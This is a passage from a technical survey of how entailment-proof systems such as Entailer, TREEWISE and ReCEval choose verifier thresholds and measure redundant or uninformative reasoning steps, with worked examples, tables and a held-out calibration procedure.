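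Tafjord and colleagues found errors of this kind in Entailer. One proof had the premises that seeds are often found inside fruits and that a strawberry is a kind of fruit, and the conclusion that seeds are often found inside a strawberry. The researchers attributed 8% of the 51 failures they analyzed, or about four questions, to exceptions and overgeneral claims like this.

A designer can check the two ends of a chain directly in three ways:

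- **Rewordings.** Score each new statement against the first statement in the chain, as well as against the previous one. True paraphrases should pass in both directions however long the chain is. In the armor example, the fourth line should fail.
- **Whole proofs.** Give the verifier all the leaves as premises and the hypothesis as the conclusion. Even a good proof may score lower here than its individual steps, because the inference is larger. The score is therefore best compared with the scores of good held-out proofs of the same depth, and a person or stronger model can review the proofs that score unusually low.
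- **Lost details.** When scoring a step, add the leaves below it to its premises. This returns "Tweety is a penguin" to the verifier's input when it judges whether Tweety can fly. A verifier that saw only two or three premises in training may handle the longer input badly, so this needs testing too.

Merging paraphrases during the search can cause the same problem. TREEWISE, the backward prover built by Weir and colleagues, treats two hypotheses as paraphrases if the cosine of their embeddings is at least 0.9, and then reuses the proof of one for the other. Two sentences may have similar embeddings only because they share a topic, so a two-way entailment test is a safer condition for reuse.

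### A copy, a weakened claim and a useful inference

The threshold interacts with how the prover ranks the steps that pass. Suppose that, from "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts electricity", a prover proposes three conclusions:

- a copy, "metal conducts electricity", which scores 0.99;
- a weakened claim, "at least part of a suit of armor conducts electricity", which scores 0.96;
- a useful inference, "a suit of armor conducts electricity", which scores 0.82.

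The table shows which one the prover chooses. In a ranking by content, one claim ranks above another if the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first. A copy of a premise ranks last because it adds nothing to the premises.

| Ranking | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| By score | copy | copy |
| By score, after a filter removes copies | weakened claim | weakened claim |
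| By content | useful inference | weakened claim |

When candidate steps are ranked by score, a threshold removes only the lowest-ranked ones, so it never changes which comes first unless it rejects them all. If they are ranked by content instead, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the top candidate from the useful inference to the weakened claim. A strict threshold can therefore produce over-cautious proofs even if the prover searches for informative steps.

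Ranking by content risks selecting a false claim. The claim that a suit of armor conducts electricity better than copper has even more content than the useful inference, so if it scored 0.72, it would be selected at a threshold of 0.7. Under this ranking, only the threshold keeps false claims out.

One way to balance the two is to give each step a value and a cost. Let B be the benefit of accepting a step if it is valid, and C the harm if it is not. If the step score s is an accurate probability, accepting the step is worthwhile when

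s × B > (1 − s) × C, or equivalently s > C / (B + C)

A threshold of 0.5 therefore implies that a bad step does as much harm as a good one does good, while a threshold of 0.9 implies that it does nine times as much. A copy has no benefit, so B = 0 and the required score is 1. No copy is worth accepting, however little harm a bad step does.

Suppose an invalid step carries a penalty of 3, and that the useful inference is worth 3 and the weakened claim 1. The expected value of the useful inference is 0.82 × 3 − 0.18 × 3 = 1.92. The expected value of the weakened claim is 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.84, and that of the copy is −0.03. The useful inference therefore has the highest expected value, despite having the lowest score. The values of B are hard to find because a verifier doesn't supply them.

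### How Entailer prunes, stops and answers

Entailer shows how these choices work together in a complete system. Its score for a proof of a hypothesis is the product of the premise scores and the step score:

proof score = score(premise 1) × ... × score(premise n) × step score

A premise's score is either the model's direct score for its truth or the score of the premise's own proof, whichever is higher, so the formula applies at every level of the tree. The search follows these rules:

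1. The model proposes several sets of premises for the hypothesis, six in the best configuration. For lower levels of the tree, it proposes one set per premise.
2. Entailer discards any set in which a premise or the inference scores below 0.5, and keeps the set with the highest product.
3. It tries to prove those premises only if the step score is higher than the model's confidence in its direct judgment of the hypothesis. No premise can score above 1, so the product can never exceed the step score, and a proof that fails this test could not win.
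4. It stops at a maximum depth, which Tafjord and colleagues set to 1 or 3.
5. If a premise's own proof scores no higher than the direct judgment, Entailer discards that proof and treats the premise as a leaf.
6. At the top level, it keeps a proof of at least one step, even if the direct judgment is more confident.

When no proof scores higher than the model's direct answer, Entailer still selects the answer option with the best proof, so every answer comes with the argument that led to its selection. Tafjord and colleagues also tried using whichever was more confident, the proof or the direct judgment. The selected answer then was not the one with the highest-scoring proof on 16.8% of OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of questions from QuaRTz, a set about qualitative relationships, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Other systems could decline to answer, which is safer if people will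 rely on the proof but leaves more questions unanswered.

A product rule with a low threshold can still produce multi-step proofs. With a depth limit of 3, 162 of Entailer's 500 OpenBookQA proofs had depth 1, 232 had depth 2, and 106 had depth 3. On QuaRTz, about a third reached the limit. Entailer deepens a proof only if this raises the score, so the extra factors in the product count against a deeper proof only when the premises were already credible. The deeper proofs did not make its answers significantly more accurate, and raising the limit from 1 to 3 increased the time per question from about 80 seconds to 360.

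The same rules let some near-tautologies through. Suppose the model gives a hypothesis a direct score of 0.60 and a reworded version 0.63, and a linking premise and the inference each score 0.99. The proof scores 0.63 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.617, so it beats the direct score without adding any support. Proposing six sets of premises and keeping the best makes this more likely, because only one rewording has to score slightly higher by chance. Requiring a proof to win by a margin, such as 0.05, would reject this proof, but also some proofs that help only a little.

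### Do strict thresholds make proofs shallow?

Strict thresholds may make proofs shallower, because a deeper proof has more steps that must all pass. The published evidence for this is indirect.

The best evidence for it comes from the classifiers that Weir and colleagues tested on RDTE, their set of labelled decompositions. Precision is the percentage of accepted decompositions that are valid, and recall is the percentage of valid ones that the classifier accepts. The GPT-4 rows cover two prompts and two cutoffs on its five-point scale.

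| Classifier | Science: precision | Science: recall | Wikipedia: precision | Wikipedia: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on GPT-4's scores | 68 | 57 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-4 with rules and examples, accepting only 5 | 55 | 90 | 49 | 74 |
| GPT-4 with rules and examples, accepting 4 or 5 | 49 | 100 | 45 | 86 |
| GPT-4 with rules only, accepting only 5 | 59 | 57 | 47 | 60 |
| GPT-4 with rules only, accepting 4 or 5 | 39 | 100 | 35 | 91 |

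For every 100 valid science decompositions, the small classifier accepts 57, along with about 27 invalid ones. GPT-4 with examples accepts 90, along with about 74 invalid ones. The two models differ in more than strictness, but GPT-4's results with a rules-only prompt show the effect of the cutoff alone. Raising it from 4 to 5 increased precision from 39 to 59 and cut recall from 100 to 57. Weir and colleagues trained the small classifier on scores from this prompt, which tells GPT-4 that it rarely gives a 5, so some of the classifier's strictness may come from the prompt.

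Low recall limits proof depth less when the prover has more alternative decompositions. Suppose a proof needs three levels, with one valid decomposition at each, and errors are independent. The small classifier would accept all three with probability 0.57³, or 19%, against 73% for GPT-4 with examples. With three valid decompositions at each level, the small classifier would have a 78% chance of accepting at least one at every level. TREEWISE prompts for about 40 decompositions per hypothesis, which makes a strict filter less likely to block a proof, although many of the 40 may be similar.

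Despite its low recall, the stricter filter improved the full system. Using classifiers trained on GPT-4's RDTE scores raised TREEWISE's accuracy from 72.8% to 79.2% on EntailmentBank questions and from 46.1% to 51.3% on the Wikipedia questions. Weir and colleagues had weighted precision more heavily than recall because one bad decomposition sends a backward search down a false branch, while the search may find a substitute for a good one that was rejected.

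Tree quality also improved, from 71.6 to 75.2 on the EntailmentBank questions. But each tree's score is the lowest score GPT-4 gives any of its steps, so trees with fewer steps tend to score higher. If each step has an independent 80% chance of being good, a one-step tree has only good steps 80% of the time, and a four-step tree 41% of the time. A stricter filter could therefore raise this score just by producing shorter trees.

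The lengths of NLProofS proofs are evidence against the hypothesis. On the validation questions with distractors, Yang and colleagues report that the full system's proofs averaged 2.9 steps, compared with 2.7 for the stepwise prover without search or verifier, 2.6 for a model that writes the whole proof at once, and 3.2 for the human proofs. Proofs were therefore slightly longer with search and a verifier than without them. The full system's advantage over the stepwise prover in finding the right supporting facts was also clearer for longer proofs.

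However, this comparison adds the search and the verifier together, so the extra length may come from the search exploring more steps. NLProofS also has no strict cutoff to test, because its search only ranks candidate steps. It combines their scores by taking the minimum, which doesn't penalize length. The result shows that a verifier needn't shorten proofs, but it provides little evidence about a threshold of 0.9.

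*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) measures strictness directly, though not its effect on depth. GPT-5-mini judged steps from PRM800K, a labelled collection of mathematical solutions, and marked 83.1% as correct, while the human labels implied 91.3%. The researchers then summarized its errors in plain text, such as how far it underrated computation and verification steps, and added the summary to its prompt for grading new steps. This narrowed the gap between its acceptance rate and the human rate from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points and halved its false alarms.

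The feedback made GPT-5-mini less strict but did not make it better at separating good steps from bad when both are weighted equally. Its effect is like moving a threshold, which is useful for a verifier that answers only "yes" or "no" and so has no score to adjust. The feedback also narrowed the gap on other material, including science and logic problems, for capable models that were too strict, but it failed for models that lacked the skill to judge the steps. The PRM800K result reflects more than validity, because the researchers counted neutral steps as unsound, and many neutral steps are merely redundant.

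None of these experiments measured the depth of the same prover's proofs at several thresholds. A designer can do this while choosing a threshold.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out proofs

The procedure needs hypotheses that were not in the system's training data, some known to be true and others known to be false. It also needs human labels for steps the prover generated, because steps from a hand-built collection are usually cleaner than the ones the verifier will score.

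1. **Fix the copy filter and the aggregation rule.** The minimum or product is the safer choice. Changing either one later will change the best threshold.
2. **Count copies separately.** Suppose the system accepts 100 steps, of which 60 are copies, 30 are other valid steps and 10 are invalid. Precision is 90% with the copies and 75% without them, and the second figure is the useful one.
3. **Run the whole search at each threshold**, for example from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with the same time limit. Rescoring saved proofs isn't enough, because the threshold changes which branches the search explores.
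4. **Record precision, coverage, false proofs and depth.** Coverage is the share of true hypotheses for which the system finds an accepted proof. False proofs are accepted proofs of false hypotheses.
5. **Compare depth on the same hypotheses.** A strict threshold may lose the hypotheses that need deep proofs, and this lowers the average depth even if the remaining proofs haven't changed.
6. **Choose the threshold with the highest coverage** among those that keep false proofs below an agreed limit.
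7. **Test the choice on a fresh set**, and keep the old threshold if the new one does no better. Murugaboopathy and colleagues use a similar safeguard, reverting to the original ratings if feedback doesn't narrow the gap on a new batch of 100 to 500 labelled steps.

The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Measure | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
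| Precision, without copies | 78% | 86% | 94% |
| Coverage of true hypotheses | 64% | 58% | 37% |
| False hypotheses with an accepted proof | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| Average depth, all accepted proofs | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Average depth, hypotheses proved at every threshold | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

If the limit on false proofs is 10%, the best threshold is 0.7. Precision is highest at 0.9, but that threshold loses more than a third of the proofs found at 0.7. The average depth of accepted proofs also falls sharply at 0.9, but it hardly changes for the hypotheses that the system proves at every threshold. The average falls here because the prover can't finish the deep proofs at 0.9, not because it writes shallower proofs of the same claims. A designer might therefore gain more from better candidate steps at the deeper levels than from a lower threshold.

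If depth did fall on the shared hypotheses, the designer should compare the proofs. A shorter proof may have dropped padding, merged two steps into one that the verifier still accepts, or stopped at a premise that still needed proof. A length penalty or bonus can't distinguish these cases. *CoLD* (2025), which studies process reward models that favor long mathematical solutions, found that a length penalty alone shortened solutions without making them more accurate, and suggests that the penalty may have removed useful steps along with redundant ones.

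The designer should also repeat the test after changing the prover, because a threshold that works for ordinary steps may fail once a prover has learned to split every inference into parts that each score 0.95.

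## Measuring how much a step contributes to the conclusion

The rule that weighs a step's expected benefit against its expected harm requires a value for B, the benefit of a valid step. A verifier doesn't provide one, and the classical measure of information doesn't help because it assigns zero to every valid conclusion. Researchers have instead compared each step with earlier ones, measured how much it helps a model predict the answer, or checked whether the argument works without it.

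### Similarity to earlier steps

A step that closely resembles an earlier one probably adds little. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, built a suite of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, and two of them look for repetition. Repetition-Step turns every step into a vector with an embedding model and finds the two most similar steps in the chain:

Repetition-Step = (1 − highest cosine between any two steps) / 2

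The score is 0 if the chain contains an exact copy of a step and 0.5 if its two most similar steps have a cosine similarity of 0. Repetition-Token matches each word of a step with the most similar word in an earlier step and averages the similarities. A higher score means less repetition on both metrics.

Neither score detects a step that is new but irrelevant. ROSCOE has a separate Redundancy score for that, which compares each step with a human-written solution to the same problem and takes the similarity of the worst-matching step. This score needs a reference solution for every problem, and it penalizes a good step that the reference leaves out.

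Golovneva and colleagues tested the suite on two kinds of reasoning. The first was human-written reasoning from several collections, including EntailmentBank. They altered half of it by rules, for example by repeating a step or negating a statement. The second was written by language models, and five expert annotators marked it for nine kinds of error, including redundancy (information the answer doesn't need) and repetition (a step that paraphrases an earlier one).

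They compared the scores with the labels using a correlation measure called Somers' D. Among all pairs of one sound chain and one flawed chain, D is the share in which the sound chain has the better score, minus the share in which the flawed chain does. It is 1 if the score separates the two groups perfectly and 0 if the score is no better than chance. With no ties, a D of 0.66 means that the score ranks 83% of the pairs correctly. Kendall's tau, a more common measure, suits this comparison less well because the label has only two values, so many chains are tied on the label and tau cannot reach 1 even for a perfect score.

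On EQASC, a set of explanations for answers to commonsense questions, the repetition scores found every chain with a duplicated step (D = 1). Across the altered collections, the best ROSCOE score had a D between 0.79 and 1.00, compared with 0.54 to 0.82 on reasoning that models wrote. Each figure is for the kind of error the scores detected best, so typical detection was worse.

Similarity scores also separate good proofs poorly from repetitive ones, because the steps of a good proof tend to share a topic. Suppose the two most similar steps in a sound armor proof have a cosine of 0.80. Its Repetition-Step score is 0.10, and adding an exact copy of a step lowers the score to 0. A threshold has to fall between these two scores, and the gap shrinks as proofs get longer. A three-step chain has 3 pairs of steps and a 17-step chain has 136, so the longer chain is more likely to contain two similar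 steps by chance. The score is also 0 whether the chain has one copy or ten.

A cutoff that works on one dataset may fail on others. For another ROSCOE score, which measures how well a whole chain matches the problem, a cutoff of about 0.95 separated altered from unaltered chains in EntailmentBank but would have flagged almost every EQASC chain, altered or not. Golovneva and colleagues found this problem in both their own scores and the older ones they tested.

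### Information that a given model can use

Similarity can show that a step repeats something, but whether the step brings the reader closer to the answer depends on what the reader can work out alone. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) includes this limit in its definition of information. In one of its examples, an encrypted message contains an opponent's plans. Classical theory treats the message as highly informative about the plans, although someone who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting the message increases the usable information, even though the plain text contains nothing that the cipher text lacked. Similarly, a valid proof step can make information already in the premises usable to the reader.

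The definition starts with a family of models, V, such as every version of one neural network that training could produce. The V-entropy of an answer Y given an input X is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any model f in V can reach

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the answer y after receiving x. V-information is the amount by which the input reduces this surprise, with ∅ standing for an empty input:

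I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contained every possible function, this would equal Shannon's classical quantity. Both formulas give averages over a whole dataset. To score a single case, researchers use pointwise V-information, where g is the best model with the input and g′ the best model without it:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g\[x\](y) − log₂ g′\[∅\](y)

The pointwise value can be negative, which means that the model would have predicted the answer better by ignoring x.

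Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, apply the pointwise measure to reasoning steps. They give both models the earlier steps, so that the difference reflects only the new one. If p is the model's probability for the answer, then

gain of step i = log₂ p(answer | steps 1 to i) − log₂ p(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

The table gives an example with invented probabilities. The hypothesis is that a suit of armor can complete an electric circuit.

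| Step | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.30 | |
| Armor is made of metal and metal conducts electricity, so a suit of armor conducts electricity | 0.60 | log₂(0.60 / 0.30) = 1 |
| Metal conducts electricity | 0.60 | log₂(0.60 / 0.60) = 0 |
| A conductor can complete a circuit, so a suit of armor can complete a circuit | 0.90 | log₂(0.90 / 0.60) = 0.58 |

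An entailment verifier should accept all three steps, but the copied one has no gain.

The gains in a chain always add up to log₂(final probability / initial probability), here log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Padding the chain or splitting a step therefore can't raise the sum unless it raises the model's confidence in the hypothesis. For example, if the prover splits the first step in two, so that the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.42 and then to 0.60, the gains are 0.49 and 0.51, which still total 1 bit. Padding or splitting can raise the sum of the verifier's step scores even when the model's confidence doesn't change.

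Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on human-written chains to generate the answer sentence from part of a chain. Their score averages the log-probability over the words and word pieces of that sentence, so its values are smaller than those in the table. If the sentence has ten words and word pieces, doubling its probability counts as 0.1 bit. They found that giving the model only the previous two steps worked slightly better than giving it all of them, with a D of about 0.69 against 0.64. With the shorter context, however, a step copied from five steps back may score as informative because the original is no longer in the model's input.

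### Information gain compared with similarity

Prasad and colleagues compared the two approaches on EntailmentBank chains that they had altered by repeating an intermediate conclusion word for word, adding a machine-written paraphrase of one, or adding a true but irrelevant sentence. For a chain about daylight in the northern hemisphere, the irrelevant sentence was that daylight is when the sun shines. The baseline is ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. Each number is Somers' D.

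| Added step | ReCEval's information gain | Best ROSCOE score | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

Information gain did about equally well on all three kinds of padding, while similarity did worse as the added step looked less like the rest of the chain. For irrelevant sentences, information gain ranked about 84% of pairs correctly and the best ROSCOE score 77%, but for paraphrases the difference was only two percentage points. The ROSCOE column shows the best of several scores for each row, which gives ROSCOE a slight advantage.

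Cosine similarity detects exact copies better than information gain does, because a copy has a cosine of 1 with its original and two different steps almost never do. Information gain is noisier. Repeating a sentence changes the model's input, so the probability of the answer usually moves a little even though the sentence adds nothing new. A filter that rejected every chain containing a step without positive gain would miss 36% of the chains with a verbatim repetition, because every step in them had positive gain, including the copied one. It would also reject 27% of the unaltered human-written chains. It makes more sense to run a string comparison first and use information gain only on what remains.

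Word problems from GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, show the opposite weakness of similarity. In one solution that Prasad and colleagues present, a model found the total volume of some boxes and then multiplied it by 1, which human judges marked as repetition. In another, which had no marked errors, the model counted potted plants on 40 window ledges, and nearly every step mentioned plants or ledges. ROSCOE's repetition score wrongly ranked the first solution higher, at 0.46 against 0.01, while information gain ranked the second higher, at 0.68 against 0.12. The researchers chose these examples, however, and across the GSM-8K solutions the advantage of information gain was small. On steps with redundant information, it had a D of 0.55, against 0.51 for the best ROSCOE score. On repetition, ROSCOE reached 0.98 against 0.87 for information gain, but too few solutions had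 that error for the comparison to mean much.

### Steps that only assert the answer

A step that states the answer outright has the largest possible gain. In the circuit example, a prover could write "a suit of armor can complete an electric circuit" as its first step. If this raises the model's probability for that sentence from 0.30 to 0.99, the gain is 1.72 bits, more than the total for the three-step proof.

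Researchers first ran into this problem with rationales, short texts that explain why an answer is right. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, observe that models often write rationales that merely combine the question with the answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", such a rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Measures based on accuracy treat it as a good explanation, since anyone who reads it will choose the right answer. REV instead uses this empty rationale, b, as the baseline and measures what the real rationale, r, adds to it:

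REV = log g\[r, b\](answer) − log g′\[b\](answer)

A positive REV score means that the rationale adds new information supporting the answer, zero means that it adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means that it doesn't support the answer. On a set of commonsense questions, the empty rationales scored low on REV, as its definition requires, but quite high on two accuracy-based measures. Human-written rationales ranked first on all three measures.

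REV's baseline, b, already contains the answer. If the model can read the answer from b, little uncertainty remains for a good rationale to remove. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written facts were that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers compared such facts with texts that gave the answer away. The table shows the plain information gain, REV, and their own measure, RORA. The numbers are comparable within a column but not between columns.

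| Explanation | Plain gain | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated as one sentence | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Plain gain gave the bare answer more than five times the score of the facts. If the scores use natural logarithms, the bare answer's 0.673 is close to 0.693, the gain from moving from an even guess to certainty, so the bare answer removed nearly all the uncertainty. REV handled the restated question well but rewarded the bare answer and gave the facts a negative score. Only RORA ranked both explanations that contain the facts above the two that don't.

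RORA trains the evaluating model to ignore words in a rationale that give away the answer. A very small model first predicts the answer from the rationale alone. Because this model is too weak to reason, the words it relies on probably leak the answer. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, producing versions of the rationale that differ only in those words. The evaluator then trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards features that predict the answer equally well in each one.

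This remedy is a poor fit for proofs, because the last step of every complete proof states the hypothesis, and an evaluator that ignored the hypothesis would ignore that step. A validity check solves the problem more simply. Suppose each valid step is worth its gain in bits and an invalid step carries a penalty of 3, as in the earlier example of expected value.

| Step | Gain | Step score | Expected value |
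|---|---|---|---|
| Armor is made of metal and metal conducts electricity, so a suit of armor conducts electricity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 × 1.00 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |
| Metal conducts electricity (copied) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0 − 0.01 × 3 = −0.03 |
| A suit of armor can complete an electric circuit (bare assertion) | 1.72 | 0.20 | 0.20 × 1.72 − 0.80 × 3 = −2.06 |

Combining the verifier's score with the gain selects the useful step, whereas the score alone would rank the copy first and the gain alone would rank the bare assertion first.

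In a backward proof, a restated hypothesis passes the validity check and also has a high gain, so the filter against backward restatements has to run first.

ReCEval combines its information gain score with validity scores, and the combination slightly improved accuracy in the one practical test that Prasad and colleagues ran. They had a weak language model write 20 solutions to each GSM-8K problem and kept the one with the best score. Accuracy was 17.3% with no selection, 18.7% with information gain, 19.6% with the validity scores, and 20.5% with both.

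The researchers also tried an information-based validity score, which measures how much the premises help a model write the conclusion. It detected invented content better than an entailment classifier did, with a D of 0.89 against 0.71, but it hardly detected negated conclusions (0.14 against 0.86). A copied premise would probably also score very well, because a sentence already in the input is very easy to predict. An entailment classifier is therefore safer to combine with information gain.

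### Preparation that pays off later

A step can be essential and still have no gain of its own. Suppose the prover first writes "metal conducts electricity", and the model's probability for the hypothesis stays at 0.30 because the proof does not yet include what armor is made of. The prover then writes "armor is made of metal", and the probability rises to 0.60. The second statement gets credit for the full one-bit gain, and the first gets none. If the prover reversed the order, "metal conducts electricity" would get the credit instead, although the proof would be the same.

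ReCEval (Prasad et al.) makes this worse by giving a whole chain the gain of its least informative step, on the principle that a chain is only as good as its weakest part. That principle suits validity, but when applied to contribution, it gives a proof with one necessary preparatory step the same score of zero as a proof with one useless step. Writing a proof in smaller, more careful steps can also lower its score. In the splitting example, the total gain stayed at 1 bit, but the minimum fell from 1 to 0.49.

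One remedy is to score several consecutive steps as a unit. Prasad and colleagues counted the chains in which every run of k consecutive steps had a positive total gain.

| Chains | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, unaltered | 72.7% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| With a verbatim repetition | 36.4% | 69.4% | 80.7% |
| With a paraphrase | 35.3% | 70.5% | 81.4% |
| With an irrelevant sentence | 38.6% | 73.4% | 82.8% |

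Measuring longer runs of steps avoids penalizing steps that prepare for later ones, but it also hides padding next to a useful step. The gap between good chains and those with a verbatim repetition shrinks from 36 percentage points at k = 1 to 11 at k = 3. Single steps are therefore better for finding padding, and a run of two is a reasonable second check before a filter deletes anything.

Another remedy is to use a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the statements. One method starts from the finished proof, deletes one statement at a time, and records how far the probability of the hypothesis falls. A more thorough method averages a statement's gain over every order in which the statements could appear, which is called the Shapley value in game theory. The table applies both methods to the two facts above and a copy of one of them, assuming that the probability is 0.60 when both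 facts are present in some form and 0.30 otherwise.

| Statement | Gain in the order written | Loss if deleted | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal conducts electricity | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Armor is made of metal | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Metal conducts electricity (copy) | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Deletion assigns no value to either version of the repeated fact, the same problem the removal test has with two paraphrased premises. Averaging divides the credit between the two versions but doesn't mark either as surplus. If a filter removes the copy first, deleting each remaining fact loses 1 bit and each has an average gain of 0.5, which is sensible. Averaging over all orders soon becomes impractical, since ten statements have more than 3.6 million orders, but a random sample of orders gives an estimate.

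The sum of the gains measures how much a whole proof changed the model's confidence in the conclusion, and the number of steps with a gain near zero indicates how many may be padding. Keeping the two measures separate avoids the problem with the minimum.

### Which model and which answer

A step's gain depends on the model used to measure it. If a strong model gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.95 before the proof begins, the whole proof can gain at most log₂(1 / 0.95), or 0.07 bits, however good it is. A model that is too weak may show no gain because it can't use the step. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that an input can contain a lot of information about the answer in a form so complicated that the chosen model extracts very little of it.

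The score therefore needs a model about as capable as the intended reader, but a more capable model may detect padding more accurately. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached a D of 0.58 to 0.60 on the altered chains without special training, and 0.65 to 0.67 after training on human-written chains. LLaMA-7B, several times larger, reached 0.68 to 0.70 without special training. A designer who only wants to find padding can use the larger model, but one who wants to know whether a proof helps a child or a small verifier needs a weaker one.

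Prasad and colleagues point out that gains also aren't comparable between problems, because some problems leave more to explain than others. Dividing each step's gain by the total for its proof puts proofs on a common scale. This ratio is unreliable when the total is close to zero, so it makes sense only for hypotheses to which the model initially assigned a low probability.

The measure is also relative to the model's predicted answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the problem about boxes, the walls were an inch thick and the question asked for the inner volume, so the correct answer was 72 cubic inches. The model ignored the walls and answered 360, and ReCEval measured how much each step helped to predict 360. REV has the same property, which is why Chen and colleagues present it as a complement to accuracy. A rationale for a wrong answer can score well if it supports that answer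 with new information.

If the correct answer is known, as on a benchmark, the gain should be measured towards that answer. During a search it isn't known, and the only protection against a wrong answer is that the steps are valid and the leaves are true. A prover choosing between several answers could also compute the gain towards each and prefer steps that favor one over the others. A step that makes all of them more probable mostly establishes the topic. None of these studies tested this rule.

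A step with a negative gain can also be useful. If the hypothesis is false, a forward prover may derive a valid conclusion that makes the hypothesis less probable. A filter that deleted every step with a negative gain would remove this evidence against the hypothesis. A search should keep valid steps with large negative gains and treat them as a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

### Whether later steps use a step

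Another measure of a step's contribution is whether later steps use it. *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) applies this idea while a model is still writing its solution. At each point, the search keeps three partial solutions and generates two candidate next steps for each. It discards candidates whose conclusions are too similar to earlier ones and favors those that use earlier conclusions no step has used yet. It identifies which earlier steps a candidate uses by measuring how much attention the model gives to each of them while writing the candidate.

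The similarity test compares runs of three words, which separates copies from useful conclusions better than comparing single words. "A suit of armor conducts electricity" shares half its content words with "metal conducts electricity" but no run of three words. The test still misses most paraphrases, such as "metals are conductors of electricity", which also shares no three-word run with the original.

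Wang and colleagues also counted repeated steps in finished solutions. They called a step redundant if its conclusion shared more than 70% of its three-word sequences with an earlier conclusion. Llama3.2-3B, a small language model, repeated itself most on deductive problems, which contain many similarly worded facts and rules. The search reduced the repeats substantially, partly by design, because the filter uses the same kind of word overlap as the count.

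The accuracy results are better evidence, though the test sets are small. On FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, adding the novelty filter to an ordinary search raised accuracy from 41.2% to 45.1%, or eight more problems. Favoring unused conclusions added three more. On 280 questions from many academic subjects, the two changes added five and four correct answers, respectively. With a model trained to reason at length, the full search cut the average FOLIO solution from 1,105 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 588 and raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.1%.

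Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, examine finished solutions and search for the shortest part that is enough to reach the answer. Their method has four stages:

1. GPT-5 divides the solution into steps, labels the role of each one, such as inference, verification or correction, and marks steps that repeat one another.
2. A program links the steps into a graph. It adds shortcuts that bypass a step if a later one corrects it, and that bypass a check if the check only confirms what came before.
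3. The program lists the paths from the start to a correct answer, shortest first.
4. GPT-5 judges whether the answer follows from the steps on a path alone. The first path that passes is the "shortest effective path".

The redundancy ratio is the share of steps that lie off this path:

R = (all steps − steps on the path) / all steps

Li and colleagues tested 21 reasoning models on 896 questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average ratio ranged from 0.33 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.87 for Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 150 steps per solution, about 12 of which were on the path.

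Differences in step size make the ratio hard to compare between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 5,100 tokens in 13 steps, or nearly 400 tokens per step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 21 tokens per step. Their ratios were 0.38 and 0.37, but a 400-token step can contain a lot of padding that counting whole steps does not measure.

The pipeline's results had 94% agreement across three runs. To check that the short paths kept the essential reasoning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite them with the final answer hidden, then gave them back to the models that had produced them. The models kept their accuracy 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that had solved a problem once could often solve it again without the path. GPT-5 also performs most of the pipeline's steps, so a systematic mistake in its judgment would appear in every run.

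The ratio counts every successful check as redundant, the strict convention Nie and colleagues used to label repeated checks. Li and colleagues found that redundant steps were common throughout the middle of solutions, but they suspect that some of these steps help a model keep track of its reasoning.

In an entailment tree, each step names its premises, so a program can build the graph without using GPT-5. Tracing back from the hypothesis, as a forward search already does, removes any step that nothing uses. To test each remaining intermediate conclusion, the designer can replace it in the next step with its own premises and have the verifier score the result. If the conclusion is only a restatement, the score should hardly change. If it comes from an over-small step, the score should fall a little but stay above the threshold. If it comes from a substantial inference, the score should fall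 sharply, because the verifier now has to make two inferences at once.

The bypass test needs one verifier call for each intermediate conclusion. It avoids the difficulty with preparation because it starts from the finished proof. As with redundant premises, it must remove one step at a time and rescore the rest. Its result applies only to the verifier that ran it, so a system that writes for people should run the test with a weaker verifier or human readers before deleting any steps.

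## Training a prover on step scores without encouraging padding or over-caution

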